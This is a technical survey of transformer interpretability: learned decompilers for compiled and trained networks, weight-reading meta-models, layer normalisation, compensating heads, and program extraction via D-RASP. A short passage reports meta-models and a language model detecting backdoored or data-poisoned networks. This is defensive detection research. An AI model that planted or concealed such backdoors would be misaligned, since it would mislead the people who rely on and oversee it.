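| Parameters in the decompiler | 774 million | 377 million | 377 million |
| Tokens correct | 73.0% | 66.4% | 60.2% |
| Programs with over 50% of tokens correct | 95.4% | 87% | 88.9% |
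| Programs with over 70% correct | 58.4% | 38% | 8.4% |
| Programs with over 90% correct | 13.3% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole programs correct | 0.3–0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Baker considered the 60 per cent token accuracy for distilled models impressive, given that all their weights came from training. Average token accuracy falls by only about 6 or 7 points at each stage. But the share of programs that the decompiler got mostly right falls much faster, and for distilled models almost none were good enough to be useful. A program with 60 per cent of its tokens correct will usually contain several wrong operations or connect the right ones incorrectly.

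### What the decline shows

The most obvious complication is that the decompiler for distilled models learned from about a thirteenth as many networks as the one for compiled models. Thurnherr's results suggest that the amount of data matters a lot. In the test that supplies the correct preceding tokens, his decompiler reproduced about 15 per cent of programs exactly after an early run on 50,000 examples, and about 30 per cent with 550,000.

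Baker's decompilers for compressed models overfitted badly, memorising the training examples instead of learning rules that apply to new ones. He suspected that training the compression matrix adds noise to the weights that makes every network unique, so a decompiler can memorise which program goes with each network. But he had also seen overfitting on compiled models when he had only 300,000 of them, and it largely went away with more data and more varied inputs. So part of the problem may have been that the later datasets were too small. Baker wasn't sure of the cause, and didn't rule out a flaw in how he had generated the compressed models.

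The difference in the decompilers' size probably matters less. Baker tried decompilers of four sizes on compressed models, and the smallest, with 10 million parameters, was about as accurate on new networks as much larger decompilers. The noise he added to the weights to reduce overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, because it made little difference on compiled models.

The cleanest comparison is between compressed and distilled models, because Baker used the same decompiler architecture and training settings for both. The dataset was about half as large for distilled models, but the share of programs with over 70 per cent of tokens correct fell by more than three quarters, from 38 per cent for compressed models to 8.4 per cent for distilled ones. Halving the data seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, so training the remaining weights probably made the programs harder to recover.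 Baker could have checked this by training a decompiler on only 71,000 of the compressed models.

It is also unclear what the lower scores mean, because a decompiler can get many tokens right without learning anything from the weights. In the table for `frac_prevs`, the results are simply `v1`, `v2` and `v3`. If Baker numbers the variables in order, the last token on each line is always predictable. Three of the five operations never use the third input, so if all five are equally common, "none" is the right guess there 60 per cent of the time. These two columns alone would give a blind guesser about 32 per cent of all tokens:

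(1 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.32

A better guesser would also use which operations are common at the start of a program and the tendency of Baker's generator to reuse recent variables. The gain is hard to estimate. The true figure for a blind guess could be well below 60 per cent or close to it, and Baker reports no such baseline.

Decompilers got more than half of a program's tokens right for 87 per cent of programs with compressed models and 88.9 per cent with distilled models, but the results differ greatly at the 70 per cent threshold. With distilled models, about four fifths of all programs had between 50 and 70 per cent of their tokens right, compared with about half with compressed models. This gives some reason for concern, because a decompiler that had learned what RASP programs usually look like, but not much about the individual network, would probably produce such a narrow range. So would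 one that reads a few easy features from the weights, such as the number of layers, and guesses the rest.

Training the same decompiler on networks paired with the wrong programs would be a simple way to measure how much of its accuracy comes from guessing. Without such a test, Baker's results don't establish that the decompiler could recover much information about the programs from distilled weights.

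Even a high score would have been easier to achieve than on an ordinary network, because the second term in Baker's loss constrains the student's intermediate layers. When the input is x a c x, a student of the compiled `frac_prevs` has to produce 1, 0, 0, 1 in its first MLP layer and the running averages of those values in its second attention layer.

The small datasets probably make the trained weights look harder to decompile than they are, but the lack of a baseline and the imitation of the teacher's layers may make the decompiler look more capable than it is. The results could mean that readable structure is lost gradually, as the staged approach requires, but they could also mean that almost all of it is gone by the time all the weights are trained.

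### Ordinarily trained networks

There seems to be no published test of a decompiler of this kind on an ordinarily trained transformer. In slides about his project, Baker lists a test on some of the parameters of BERT, a language model trained on natural text, as a possible next step, but the thesis contains no such test. In 2026, Huang and colleagues wrote that recovering a compact program from a trained transformer had still been an open problem before their work. They recover programs from ordinarily trained transformers, but they use a series of mathematical simplifications instead of a learned decompiler.

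Researchers have had more success with simpler questions about trained weights. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023), a group that included Baker trained a meta-model on about 4,000 image classifiers. Some of these had a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input, and the meta-model identified them with over 99 per cent accuracy. The group also worked on recovering programs, but *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes that work as generating RASP from compiled Tracr models. The group apparently had no results on recovering programs from ordinarily trained networks.

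Atkinson tried a somewhat harder task. He took an image classifier, reset about a third of its weights, and retrained it to recognise one of a thousand types of object. He then trained a meta-model on 60,000 such networks to predict from a new network's weights which type it recognised. The correct answer was among the meta-model's top ten predictions 47 per cent of the time. When Atkinson added up to 400 copies of each network with the neurons in a different order, top-ten accuracy rose to 86 per cent, and the top prediction was correct 71 per cent of the time.

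This is encouraging for Baker's proposal to train decompilers on reordered networks, because his decompilers overfit in the same way. Reordered copies also take far less compute to produce than newly trained networks. His experiment would be worth repeating with them, although nobody knows whether they would help as much when the output is a program and the networks are transformers.

Atkinson also tested what his meta-model relied on by reordering the neurons without adjusting the other weights to match, which scrambles a network's behaviour but preserves the overall statistics of each layer. The meta-model became less accurate but still did much better than chance, so it was relying partly on those statistics. It also did poorly on networks trained to recognise two types of object. Its top two guesses included one of the two types 29 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent expected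 by chance, but included both only 1.4 per cent of the time. These networks were still image classifiers with the same architecture, so the change was small compared with the step from compiled models to ordinary transformers.

More recently, researchers have started giving weights to general-purpose language models not trained specifically as decompilers. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) followed up a report from MIT that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small networks directly. Astra produced a network that plays the video game Breakout, and then Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 independently translated the network into Python. Both models had the game's rules and could analyse the weights with code, but were not allowed to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states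 tested.

This result is much better than either learned decompiler's, and it is faithful in the strict sense. The two models also decompiled badly written Breakout networks, including one that scored a single point, and their programs reproduced the flaws. But the networks resemble compiled models more than trained ones. In an example from the original report, only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero, and the large weights into the second layer make its neurons work like switches. A network trained in the ordinary way for the same kind of game uses nearly all its weights, and most of them are small.

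The language models could recover much less from ordinarily trained weights. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had invented so that no model could already know them. From the weights, Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, such as what each action does. It had largely read the first layer, where a person can see the same information in a simple heatmap. None of these game-playing networks are transformers, but they show the same contrast that worried Thurnherr.

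Tests on small language models show a similar pattern. Using only the weights, Astra identified a model that had learned from poisoned data in 10 out of 10 attempts, but it never found the input that triggers the malicious behaviour. It could label the model correctly but not describe the mechanism. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In its tests, a language model without access to code or the network's outputs seemed to rely on "local arithmetic plus priors", and did not trace the computation through the network.

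Goworek and colleagues included a kind of control that Baker's thesis lacks. Astra and Opus 5.5 correctly identified which familiar game a network played every time. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, their accuracy fell to chance, so the models must have been getting information from the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the weaker models, did about as well with shuffled weights as with real ones, so it was probably guessing.

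### The cost of size and data

Learned decompilers have so far been much larger than the networks they read. Thurnherr and Riesen used a decompiler with about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it read, and they believe that modern language models will remain out of reach unless this ratio falls substantially. Atkinson's meta-model for image classifiers had 400 million parameters and read about 400,000 retrained weights, also a ratio of a thousand. At that ratio, a decompiler for a language model with a billion parameters would need a trillion. It may be possible to lower the ratio, since nobody has tried very hard to do so, and Baker's 10-million-parameter decompiler suggests that much of the size is unnecessary, at least when data is scarce. A decompiler could also read one part of a network at a time, but only if the parts can be understood separately.

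Producing data takes far more computation once training is involved. Baker could compile 800,000 programs in less than a day on one machine. The 150,000 compressed models took him between 20,000 and 25,000 hours of processor time, even though he had cut the time for each from the two hours that Lindner and colleagues needed to about eight minutes. He spent another 5,000 hours on the distilled models. A well-funded laboratory could manage this much computation, and a dataset of a million distilled models would be feasible. But these networks are tiny, and the processor time for each example grows with the size of the network.

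Simple tasks don't necessarily reduce the number of examples a meta-model needs. Atkinson also trained small recurrent networks, with 5,000 parameters each, to recognise either any string of the letter "a" or only those of even length. The meta-model needed more than 100,000 example networks to become good at identifying which rule a network followed.

For ordinary networks, obtaining correct labels is a greater obstacle than cost. Atkinson points out that researchers wouldn't need a meta-model if they already had a reliable way to find the labels. The semi-synthetic models made by Gupta and colleagues could be a useful next stage, but there are only 86 of them, and even Baker's 71,000 examples were too few.

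Testing a decompiler is much easier than training one, because testing doesn't require labels. Researchers could give Baker's decompiler an ordinarily trained network of a suitable size, run the program it produces, and compare the program's outputs with the network's. If they matched on many varied inputs, the decompiler would have succeeded, even if nobody knew the network's algorithm beforehand. Researchers could then ablate individual layers to check whether the network computes its answers the same way the program does.

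## Whether a trained network can be read one block at a time

Exact descriptions of every layer together describe the network exactly, because the network only runs its layers in order. Short descriptions, such as "this layer computes `is_x`", can be combined into a description of the network only if each layer's role stays the same whatever the other layers do. Tracr guarantees this, but several features of trained networks undermine it.

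### Why it works on compiled models

Because Tracr translates each operation separately and gives every variable its own subspace, only the first MLP layer of the compiled `frac_prevs` can write to `is_x`. Someone who understands that layer can treat `is_x` as a known input when studying the second attention layer.

Blocks don't always match lines of the program, however. Baker's decompiler left out lines because of merged MLP layers. Each merged operation keeps its own output subspace, so a careful reader can still separate them, but the weights don't mark where one operation ends and the next begins. Lindner and colleagues also made the compiler combine consecutive elementwise operations. If a program computed `is_x` only to turn it into `1 - is_x`, the weights would contain one lookup table for the combined function and no separate table for `is_x`.

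Counting has the opposite problem, because one operation takes up two layers. To count how many positions a `select` has marked, an attention head attends equally to the marked positions and the beginning-of-sequence token, and reads a value that is 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else. With w marked positions, the result is 1/(1 + w), which the next MLP layer converts to w. If three positions are marked, someone who looked only at the attention head would find 1/4 instead of the program's value of 3.

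### What compression does to the variables

Lindner and colleagues' compression experiments remove the separate subspaces and keep almost everything else. They freeze all the compiled weights and train a single matrix W, which has one row for each of the D original dimensions and one column for each of the d dimensions in a narrower residual stream. Layers write to the stream through W and read from it through the transpose of W. A layer that reads original dimension i then receives

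Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

where xⱼ is the value in dimension j and wⱼ is the matching row of W. If all the rows were at right angles and had length 1, the layer would receive exactly xᵢ. This is impossible when d is smaller than D, so some dimensions have to overlap or disappear.

The loss has two terms, one for the final output and one for the output of each layer. Lindner and colleagues gave them equal weight, and other weightings led to similar results. Baker later used the same two terms for his own compressed models.

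For `frac_prevs`, the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 before performance dropped. With 8 dimensions, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input dimension for the letter "x" mostly had their own directions. The dimensions for the other letters disappeared, since the program only checks whether a token is "x". The position dimensions overlapped, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. The dimension for "x" also partly overlapped with `is_x`, which carries nearly the same information. A tool that requires one dimension per variable would fail on this network, but the three lines of the program still seem to describe it.

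Compressing `sort_unique`, a program that sorts a list without duplicates, changed more than the directions. The program computes each token's target position by counting how many tokens are smaller, so the input 3 1 2 gives the target positions 2, 0 and 1. For each output position, an attention layer then finds the token with that target position.

The compressed version of the sorting program appeared to replace the one-hot code for target positions, in which the last of three positions is 0, 0, 1, with a single number. As a result, the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. This happened even though the compressed model sorted almost perfectly and the loss penalised differences between the two models' layers.

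The program is therefore no longer an exact answer key. It is still right as a coarse description, because it lists the right variables in the right order. But it is wrong about how the network encodes the target position, and probably about how the network finds a match, because comparing two numbers is a different operation from matching two categories. If tools were graded against the program, one that wrongly reported a one-hot code would score higher than one that correctly reported a single number.

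Lindner and colleagues could have made the compression more realistic by training a different matrix for each layer or changing the other weights too, but the compressed model would then have matched the program even less closely. Ordinary training doesn't penalise departures from a programmer's choice of encoding, so such changes are probably common in trained networks.

### Attention patterns that look arbitrary

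A compressed layer still does roughly the job the compiler gave it. In networks trained the ordinary way, attention patterns can look unrelated to the task, and a theorem by Wen and colleagues shows how a network with such patterns can still produce correct outputs.

The theorem concerns two-layer transformers and Dyck languages with limited nesting depth. It assumes that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, from which the second layer must predict the next bracket. After `[()`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `]`, so the network has to ignore the matched pair and find the `[` before it.

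A stack-like network would do this by attending only to the [. To see why this isn't necessary, write o and c for the first layer's outputs at an opening bracket and its partner, and q₁ and q₂ for its outputs at any two closing brackets that could come last in the input. A network that makes the best possible predictions at every input length must satisfy

(q₁ − q₂) W_QK (o − c)ᵀ = 0

provided that every bracket contributes something to the attention output. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. Changing the last bracket may raise or lower the attention scores of o and c, but it must change both by the same amount. The ratio between the attention they receive is then constant, say r to 1. If the vector that the layer copies from the closing bracket is −r times the one it copies from the opening bracket, the two cancel, whichever bracket comes last.

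Wen and colleagues prove that balance is necessary by inserting the same matched pair into the input over and over. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders would eventually outweigh the rest of the attention output, and the network could no longer identify which type of bracket was still open. The remainder must therefore be zero.

Balance doesn't limit how much attention a matched pair receives. A network can put most of its attention on matched brackets, which contribute nothing, and its attention pattern will then look like a mistake. It can also attend equally to everything, in which case the round brackets cancel and only the contribution of [ remains. In a long input this contribution is tiny, but layer normalisation scales it back up, and the MLP can compute the answer from its direction. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these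 were more than 99 per cent accurate.

No trained network predicts perfectly at every length. Wen and colleagues have a version of the theorem that limits how far a nearly perfect network can be from balance, but it applies only when the error is very small. With the bracket types and probabilities used in their experiments, the permitted error shrinks by a factor of 16 with each additional token. The experiments are therefore more informative about trained networks than the theorem is.

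These experiments used two types of bracket, nested up to four deep, in sequences of fewer than 28 tokens. Wen and colleagues trained each kind of network from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between their attention patterns on one input. The average was 2.20 for ordinary networks with position information and 2.27 without it, close to the 2.85 for random patterns. Yet all the networks were at least 97 per cent accurate on inputs of the training length. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to pass on only bracket type and depth, as in the theorem, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to depend on what the first layer can pass on, although different choices of first layer and learning rate still produced quite different patterns.

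An attention pattern can also be easy to read but irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy their input, and some heads attended only to closing brackets. The networks could copy without this seemingly meaningful pattern, because the residual stream already carries each token forward.

One also can't always tell what a network does from a single weight matrix. Wen and colleagues prove that a large transformer with random weights very probably contains an approximation of any given smaller transformer, which one can extract by setting some of the weights to zero. For any one matrix in the large network, one can extract two networks that have identical versions of that matrix but do different things. However, these extracted networks may have little in common with ones that gradient descent produces.

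These results show that one attention pattern or one matrix isn't enough to infer what a network does, though studying the attention scores together with the vectors that the layer copies may still work. The balance condition is a short, informative statement about a trained network, but checking it requires both the scores and the vectors. Wen and colleagues also used this condition in training, by penalising networks whose predictions changed when a balanced string came before the input. This reduced violations of balance and improved accuracy on inputs about 16 times longer than those in training.

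### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, which Tracr leaves out, takes the vector at each position, subtracts the average of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Neighbouring weights can absorb everything except the division. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so anything one layer writes changes what every later layer reads.

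Even when variables occupy separate subspaces, normalisation can make the reading of one depend on what layers write to the others. Suppose that three variables, each in its own dimension, have the values 3, 4 and 0. Ignoring the subtraction and constant factors, normalisation divides by the vector's length, 5, so the first variable reads as 0.6. If another layer then writes 12 to the third variable, the length becomes 13 and the first variable reads as 0.23, although nothing has written to its dimension.

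Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this obstacle from all four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average value in one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. Replacing them all at once ruined the models. The gradual procedure took only 300 to 800 training steps and raised the prediction loss by between 0.03 and 0.10 on filtered text from the Pile, a large text collection. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate this increase. On unfiltered text, the largest model also made extremely overconfident errors on a few passages.

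Removing normalisation improved one interpretability method but not another. Direct logit attribution, a common way of estimating how much an attention head contributes directly to the output, treats the standard deviation used in normalisation as fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates were off by an average of about 49 per cent of the size of the true effect. Without normalisation the error was zero, as it must be mathematically. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, became no more accurate. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other non-linear parts of the transformer are probably responsible for its errors. Removing normalisation therefore makes it easier to measure what a layer contributes directly to the output, but doesn't make layers independent of each other.

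Some neurons also depend on normalisation to have any effect. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which change the scores of all possible next tokens by almost the same amount. They affect how confident the model is through the normalisation step that follows. Someone who read these neurons in isolation would conclude that they do nothing, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. After Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation step, ablating the neurons no longer made a difference, and the model had become overconfident.

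An explanation of the modified model may not be entirely faithful to the original, because Baroni and colleagues found that the two models' internals are similar but not the same. For example, the vector at the first position is normally many times longer than the others, but this difference largely disappeared in the modified model.

### Components that compensate for each other

If ablating a layer of the compiled `frac_prevs` changes nothing, the layer is idle. In a trained network, the same result could mean that another component has compensated for the ablated layer.

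The best-known case is the GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing between two names. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, three "name-mover" heads help the model predict "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times the combined damage from ablating each alone.

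Gong and colleagues prove that a backup, a component that becomes important when the main components are removed, can be impossible to identify in the intact network. Two components can have the same activations and gradients, and no effect when ablated, even though only one of them is a backup. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main components, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 (0.5 is chance) at picking out the eight backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

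The ranking was specific to the heads that Gong and colleagues removed. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the average score fell to 0.40. This is good evidence that the method detects a particular relationship between heads, and not only general damage to the model. But the method requires the researcher to know which heads to remove, and GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which gives 487,344 possible sets of three.

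Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on. They think that some components always work against others, and that ablating the opposed components only reveals this. They tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its exact reverse (λ = −1), and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

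Each component's contribution roughly followed a straight line, a + γλ, where λ is the strength of the signal. A component that switched on as a backup would have shown a flat contribution that rose only once the signal was weak enough. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope γ, so they opposed the main neurons in proportion to the signal. Another 16 had a positive slope and passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well, although other smooth curves might have too. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach fitted a line, and all seven had negative slopes.

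If this account is right, an analyst could anticipate some of the compensation from a network's weights, without ablating anything. Ahmad and colleagues found that the size of the slope correlated with how well the main neuron's output weights lined up with the later component's input weights, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. But the alignment doesn't show whether a component opposes or supports the main neuron, so the analyst would have to examine the two together.

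Evidence from another model partly fits both accounts. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text in the language model Pythia-410M. The backup response grew as more heads were removed, and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. This resembles the release of a standing opposition. However, cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response. At least some of the compensation seems to take an indirect route, which comparing two components' weights would miss.

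### Splitting the weights differently

Heads and layers may be the wrong units for interpreting a trained network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide a network's weight matrices into simpler pieces, using optimisation to choose the divisions. Each piece reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate variables that overlap in superposition. Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms from toy models, including some with superposition.

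The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Removing the unneeded pieces, completely or partly and in any combination, should leave the output almost unchanged. During training, a search looks for the combination of removals that changes the output most. This is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. If two pieces cancel out, removing both may change nothing, so an ordinary ablation of the pair would miss them. Removing either one alone changes a lot, so the method should count both as needed.

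Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on natural text. They got about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs about 205 for an average token. Most of the pieces in the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, span all the heads in their layer.

A head-by-head analysis can miss a mechanism that is spread across a layer. In this model, one pair of pieces is responsible for much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the interaction between the two pieces, this attention collapsed in every head that had shown it to a substantial degree, so these heads largely share a single mechanism. A conventional analysis would single out one head, which mostly attends to the previous token, and the others would look like weaker versions of it.

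They also studied how the model closes brackets. After `< u , v`, it gives `>` a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two pieces in the MLP layers lowers this to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols, so the two pieces appear to help select the type of bracket. An explanation with only 14 pieces predicts `>` correctly when all the other pieces are removed, but it fails completely when the search procedure can restore some of them. For the shorter prompt `< u`, an explanation chosen to survive such a search contains 162 pieces. Even this small model uses a far more complicated mechanism for closing brackets than a stack.

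The decomposition is only partly faithful. With only the pieces the method marks as necessary, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition also fails under a longer search for damaging removals. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think some failures of this kind are acceptable, because a search can exploit noise in parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness a faithful explanation needs.

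Each piece also belongs to a single weight matrix. A piece can cross the boundaries between heads, but combining pieces across layers takes an additional step, which Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used. Their diagrams show which pieces influence which others on a given input, but calculating the model's output still requires running the model. The pieces are therefore better parts to study than heads, at least in this model, but the method does not recover a program.

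## Whether trained transformers contain short programs

Huang and colleagues recover programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way, although their networks have at most four layers and each performs a single synthetic task. Some of the programs are only three or four lines long. They found no readable program in other networks, and it isn't always clear whether the network or the method was responsible.

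An earlier paper, *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), described a similar method, MIPS, for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state forward. MIPS encodes a trained network's state as integers, which turns the network into a finite state machine. It then searches for a formula that reproduces the machine's behaviour and writes it as Python code. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 could not, while GPT-4 solved 30. Much stronger language models now exist, but MIPS has the advantage of using no human-written code. The approach doesn't apply directly to a transformer, which has no single state to encode because each position can attend to all earlier ones.

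### The length-generalisation conjecture

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* introduced the conjecture that guides Huang and colleagues, which is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task. RASP-L is a version of RASP that restricts what programs can do with positions, because ordinary RASP allows some programs that a transformer can represent but that are hard for it to learn. Arithmetic on positions is a particular problem, since it can require different weights for each input length. For example, position vectors that support it on inputs of 20 tokens may not support it on inputs of 50.

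Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the conjecture precise with another restricted dialect, C-RASP. A C-RASP program counts how many earlier positions satisfy given conditions, and can add and compare these counts. It can use positions only to pick out repeating patterns, such as every third position, or to refer to close neighbours.

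Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that is given the correct outputs for all inputs up to half the maximum length and picks roughly the simplest transformer that fits them. Simplicity here depends on such things as the number of layers and the size of the weights. If the task has a C-RASP program and the maximum length is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to that length. This is because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms to consider, and each wrong one fails at some input length, so training on long enough inputs rules them all out.

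The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent, and it gives no practical estimate of how long the training inputs must be. However, it agreed with the experiments, which included 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). The 2024 paper gives C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proves that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 tokens still worked on strings of 101 to 150 tokens for the 13 languages with a program, but failed for the other four.

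A task that a short Python program can do may be impossible in C-RASP. For example, checking whether a string contains an even number of 1s takes one bit of memory in most programming languages, but no C-RASP program can do it, and transformers have long performed poorly on it.

None of this shows that a network which generalises is running the short program. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes an early test in which Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their RASP programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and the patterns for reversing a string matched only partly.

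### Rewriting the network exactly

To find out what the networks compute, Huang and colleagues translate the whole network into their own dialect of RASP, Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), and then simplify the resulting program. D-RASP starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which represent the token and its position as one-hot vectors. In RASP, `select` either selects a pair of positions or doesn't, but in D-RASP it gives each pair a numerical score. `aggregate` then applies softmax to the scores and computes a weighted average, as an attention head does. An elementwise operation can be any function, and a `project` operation converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

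At the start, the network's residual stream at position i is E token(i) + P pos(i), where E contains a vector for each token and P a vector for each position. A head in the first layer scores a pair of positions by multiplying two such sums together, with the head's W_QK matrix in between. The product expands into four terms, which pair token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one selector. The selector that compares tokens with tokens is

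α(i, s) = token(i)ᵀ M token(s), where M = Eᵀ W_QK E

M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. If the entry in row "x" and column "a" is 3, the network adds 3 to the attention score of every "a" so far whenever it processes an "x".

M has the same size whether the residual stream has 16 dimensions or 256, and nobody has to find out which directions the network uses for which token. If two tokens' directions overlap, the interference appears in M as unwanted numbers. This avoids much of the difficulty that superposition causes for other methods, although someone still has to explain the MLP layers' functions separately.

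The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. Baroni and colleagues achieved this in GPT-2 with some fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues do not change the network's weights and only fit a constant for each normalisation step. Most failures occur at this stage of the translation.

### Why the first program is so long

Every layer reads the output of every earlier layer, and the translation keeps a separate variable for each route that information can take. Suppose a layer with four heads starts with n variables. Each head averages every variable over positions, which adds 4n variables for a total of 5n. Splitting the MLP layer into a separate function for each variable doubles this to 10n. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers.

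Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent letter in a string, both with four heads per layer. The D-RASP translation of the one-layer network has 56 lines, and the translation of the four-layer network has 16,201,616. Each head needs a selector for every pair of variables, so the fourth layer, with four heads and 2,000 variables, needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million selectors.

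The existence of a program is therefore not very informative. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) restates a theorem that supports the same conclusion for C-RASP. A language has a C-RASP program of depth k exactly when some fixed-precision transformer of depth k recognises it. It is more informative to know how much of the translated program one can remove.

### Pruning and simplifying

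Huang and colleagues avoid writing out all 16 million lines by first removing connections between whole heads and layers, as in ordinary circuit discovery, and only then splitting the remaining connections into individual routes and selectors. At each stage, they attach a trainable switch to every connection. Training balances keeping the output close to the original network's against removing as many connections as possible. They replace whatever a removed connection carried with a constant, which is also learned in training.

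They then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library. For example, if a selector's matrix has large numbers only on its diagonal, they can replace it with `key == query`. For MLPs, the library includes operations that leave the input unchanged or pick out its largest entry. They test each replacement by checking how it affects the output.

In both networks that find the most frequent letter, this process leaves the same three-line program. The program averages `token` over all positions so far, uses the averages as scores for the next token, and applies softmax. In effect, it computes `frac_prevs` for every letter at once and outputs the letter with the largest fraction. The four-layer network could have learned a far more complicated program, but almost all of its 16 million lines are unnecessary.

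Across all the published programs, library operations replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the MLPs. To understand the rest, a reader has to study a heatmap or example inputs and outputs.

Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs of up to 150 tokens. They apply this threshold before the library replacements, and two published programs end up below it, at 80 and 86 per cent. For both tasks, however, another network's final program meets the threshold. The results are fairly stable across pruning runs. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that met the threshold gave the same program, and for 17, the connections left after pruning were always a subset or superset of those in the published program.

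A 90 per cent match is weaker evidence than it seems when the network is nearly perfect, because any correct program would match it. The main reason to believe that the extracted programs describe the networks is that they come from removing parts of an exact translation. But Huang and colleagues also fit new parameters in the later steps. They refit the split MLPs and simplify the leftover matrices with a loss that rewards performance on the task. These steps could produce a program that works differently from the network, although a program as simple as the one for the most frequent letter has few ways to differ.

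One possible control is to search for a program without using the network's weights. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for constructing C-RASP programs from examples of strings inside and outside a language. If such a method found a different program that matched the network equally well, the match alone could not show which of the two the network runs.

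Evidence about the networks' internal variables would help more. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* starts from a RASP-L program for a task and checks whether a trained transformer represents the program's intermediate values. For several algorithms, a linear readout recovered these values from the activations, and interventions on the relevant directions showed that high accuracy depends on them. This is separate evidence for the conjecture. However, the method requires guessing the program beforehand, and different algorithms can share some intermediate values.

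A proof would be better still. Tan and colleagues mention two relevant lines of work. One uses an interpretation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, and the other finds circuits guaranteed to agree with the model over a continuous region of inputs. Neither scales well yet, but the networks here are tiny.

### A program for copying

One network learned to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. It receives a start marker, the string and a separator, and must output the string again, followed by an end marker. Its program has seven lines, and library operations could replace everything in it. The version below uses more descriptive names and omits the special treatment of the markers.

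1. `before = select(pos, pos, key == query - 1)` selects the position just before the current one.
2. `prev_token = aggregate(before, token)` retrieves the token there, so each position now also holds its predecessor.
3. `match = select(token, prev_token, key == query)` selects any position whose predecessor is the same as the current token.
4. `next_token = aggregate(match, token)` retrieves the token at that position.
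5. `scores = project(next_token, input == output)` gives the retrieved token a high score.
6. `default = project(bias)` slightly favours the end marker, whatever the input.
7. `prediction = softmax(scores + default)` combines the two.

The table follows the program on the string c a x. The last four columns show the positions where the network makes its predictions.

| | start | c | a | x | separator | c | a | x |
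|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `prev_token` | | start | c | a | x | separator | c | a |
| `next_token` | | | | | c | a | x | separator |
| `prediction` | | | | | c | a | x | end |

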